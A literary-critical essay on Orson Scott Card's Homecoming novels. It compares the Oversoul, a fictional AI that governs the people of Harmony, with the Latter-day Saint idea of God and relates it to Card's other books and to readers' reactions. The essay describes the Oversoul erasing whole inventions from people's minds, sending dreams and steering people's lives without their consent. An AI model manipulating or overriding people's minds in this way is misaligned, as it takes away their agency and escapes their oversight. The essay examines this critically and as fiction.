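The most obvious difference between the Oversoul and God is that people built the Oversoul, though this matters less to a Latter-day Saint than it would to most Christians. As Smith explains, Joseph Smith taught that God was once a man who became divine by gaining knowledge, with help from other advanced beings. In Latter-day Saint teaching, God lives near a star called Kolob, miracles obey natural laws, and spirit is a kind of matter. In *Mormon Science Fiction*, an Oxford University Press extract from his history of Mormon culture, Terryl Givens quotes Card's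 boast that his church has "explained godhood in a completely rationalistic way". The Oversoul runs on sunlight and keeps its memory in banks, which is odd for a god but not absurd to someone who already thinks of divinity in physical terms.

Still, God grew into his position, whereas the Oversoul started with all the power it would ever have and has been losing it since. God is also a father to the people he commands, while the Oversoul is more like a servant to people who have forgotten its origin. A child may owe a parent obedience, but it is harder to see why anyone would owe it to a machine that an ancestor switched on, so the Oversoul can ask at most for the trust its record has earned.

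The Oversoul's ignorance causes more trouble in the story. It can't explain the dreams of rats and bats, and it doubts its own conclusions. Smith shows that Card already had a theory of how mistakes get into revelation. Card blames the grammatical slips and anachronisms in the Book of Mormon on Joseph Smith, who had to put God's meaning into his own words. Luet explains Volemak's vision to him in much the same way, saying that the Oversoul supplies the knowledge and the hearer's brain supplies the pictures. Errors in God's revelations can all be attributed to the listener, but the Oversoul may have sent a mistaken message.

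The Keeper is a better candidate for God than the Oversoul because it isn't a machine, it sees further, and the Oversoul needs its advice. The Oversoul is more like a church than a god. It exercises authority on somebody else's model, enforces its rules long after everybody has forgotten the reason for them, and has to ask whether it has got them right.

The answer, when it comes, favours agency. A believer could fairly say that Card sides with Lehi in the end, and that the Oversoul had been wrong for a very long time. Smith's claim also suits the Keeper better, though not perfectly, because the Keeper locks Akma in a coma until he is sorry, which is not leaving him alone. Card took the coma from the scripture, which raises the same difficulty.

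### Guardians who stop

In *The Worthing Saga*, Card had already written about guardians who protect people too well. The guardians, the people of a planet called Worthing, stop taking away everyone's pain because life has lost its meaning without it. When pain returns, so does the contrast that makes joy worth having. Smith recognises Lehi's "opposition in all things" in this idea.

The Oversoul would survive this criticism rather well, because it never took away anyone's pain. People on Harmony bury their children and remember doing it, so their lives have plenty of opposition in Lehi's sense. The Worthing guardians changed what it was like to be alive, while the Oversoul only watches for a few inventions. But its mistakes would do more harm. If the Worthing guardians were wrong to stop, people would suffer as people on Earth always have, whereas everyone on Harmony may die if the Oversoul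 stops too early.

*The Worthing Saga* gives grounds for judging the Oversoul more harshly over stagnation. Smith mentions that in an earlier part of its story, Abner Doon destroys a dead and unchanging society so that something new can grow. Card presents this as a favour to humanity. Harmony has had the same transport for forty million years, and nobody in the Homecoming novels considers that this might be an evil in itself.

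Card's idea of what a god should want also differs between the books. In *Hot Sleep*, another version of the Worthing story, Jason Worthing founds a world and presides over its people. According to Givens, Jason says the best part of being God is creating "someone who surpasses you". The Oversoul instead breeds people who can hear it better.

Collings quotes an online review by Gareth Rees, who found Card's belief that people need grief in order to grow disturbing and "reeking of hypocrisy", though he accepted that it is a respectable Christian belief. Rees's objection is serious because only people who survive suffering can say that it deepened them. Those who died when the guardians stopped had no share in the richer joy that their deaths made possible for others. The same would be true of anyone killed by the first bomb on Harmony.

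In *Pastwatch*, the novel he published the year after *Earthborn*, Card tried a different answer. As England describes it, people two centuries from now find they could change history to prevent slavery and environmental ruin. The change would erase their own world, so the woman in charge, Tagiri, refuses to go ahead until everyone alive agrees. People vote for it once scientists show that the Earth can't recover.

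Nobody on Harmony ever got such a vote. Tagiri, though, can ask only her own contemporaries, and Columbus, whose life she plans to change, doesn't get a vote. Another group of time travellers had already altered his course by projecting a hologram on a beach, and he took it for the Holy Trinity. Card evidently kept thinking about machines that people mistake for God.

### The quarrel with atheism

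Smith also traces an argument against atheism through the Homecoming novels. In *The Call of Earth*, a character says that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either belief or unbelief, and that when two options are equal we should pick the one that makes life worth living. The next novels add that atheists are as biased as believers, and worse off because they think they are unbiased. Near the end of *Earthborn*, according to Smith, Card implies that atheists know in their hearts that God exists and are too proud to admit it. Smith compares this with a preacher of unbelief in the Book of Mormon who, after God strikes him dumb, confesses that he always knew God existed.

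The argument in *The Call of Earth* fits poorly with the plot. A woman in Basilica who finds life worth living because she believes a goddess watches over her could use it to justify continuing to believe this, but her belief would be false. The men who said the Oversoul was only a machine were right. Issib and Nafai learned the truth because they kept looking for better evidence instead of settling for the belief they liked best. The argument might still work where better evidence isn't available, but for forty million years people on Harmony would have said there was none to find about the Oversoul.

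The remark about bias is partly sound, since everybody starts from assumptions, but it doesn't follow that everybody is equally mistaken. The Oversoul could check the claim that unbelievers secretly believe, because it can read minds on Harmony. Card's readers can't, so an argument that depends on knowing what an opponent really thinks is a poor one for them to use.

### What readers made of it

The series has had a cooler reception than some of Card's other work. *Re-visioning an American Angel* (Williams 2021) ranks the Alvin Maker books among the most accomplished works of Mormon myth-making. England's 1997 survey discusses the Alvin Maker books at length but mentions Homecoming in only one clause, as a "more fully veiled version" of the scripture in space.

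Readers in the online discussion weren't much troubled by the disguise, since the names made the source obvious, but they had mixed feelings about the books. One liked the first two and found each later one stranger. A Latter-day Saint thought the early books stayed close to the scripture, and gave up partway through. Another enjoyed the series despite a "pretty weird" fifth volume, which moves quickly through a later part of the Book of Mormon. A contributor to a different discussion, *Orson Scott Card drinks Kool-aid*, read the first two and concluded that Card obviously wasn't a Mormon, because he had so little respect for the scriptures. Worthy of Note Reviews thought Card's advocacy for his church was especially visible in the novels.

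These last two readers can't both be right about Card's religion, but one is right that he kept the story, and the other that he gave God's role to a failing computer. SF Encyclopedia's *Card, Orson Scott* finds in his fiction a series of lonely, manipulative messiahs, in stories that both friends and enemies can read as manifestos. Nafai is lonely like these messiahs, but the Oversoul does most of the manipulating.

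A computer that reads minds and sends dreams also creates a storytelling problem, because the author can use it to resolve any difficulty. Card uses the Oversoul this way fairly often. When Moozh is about to marry Hushidh, the Oversoul has already sent for the one woman who can stop the wedding. When the travellers need to hunt, it gives them the reflexes of trained archers. It has also accounted for the risk of inherited disease in a small colony of cousins.

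Card would have to argue in his defence that the Oversoul's limits stay the same from book to book, and its physical limits do. It never lifts a tool or opens a door, and it can't free the children whom Elemak holds hostage on the ship. People have to do the work, and often they do it badly or refuse. The rescues also tend to require sacrifice, as when Thirsty gives up her second family to return and stop the wedding.

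The limits on its power over minds are much less clearly defined. The Oversoul can make a whole planet forget wheels, but it doesn't make Gaballufix forget the Index or Elemak forget the mutiny, and the reason is always that it is wearing out or that the man is too stubborn. Both reasons are plausible, but Card can use either one whenever the plot needs the Oversoul to fail, and he never says how worn out it is at any given time.
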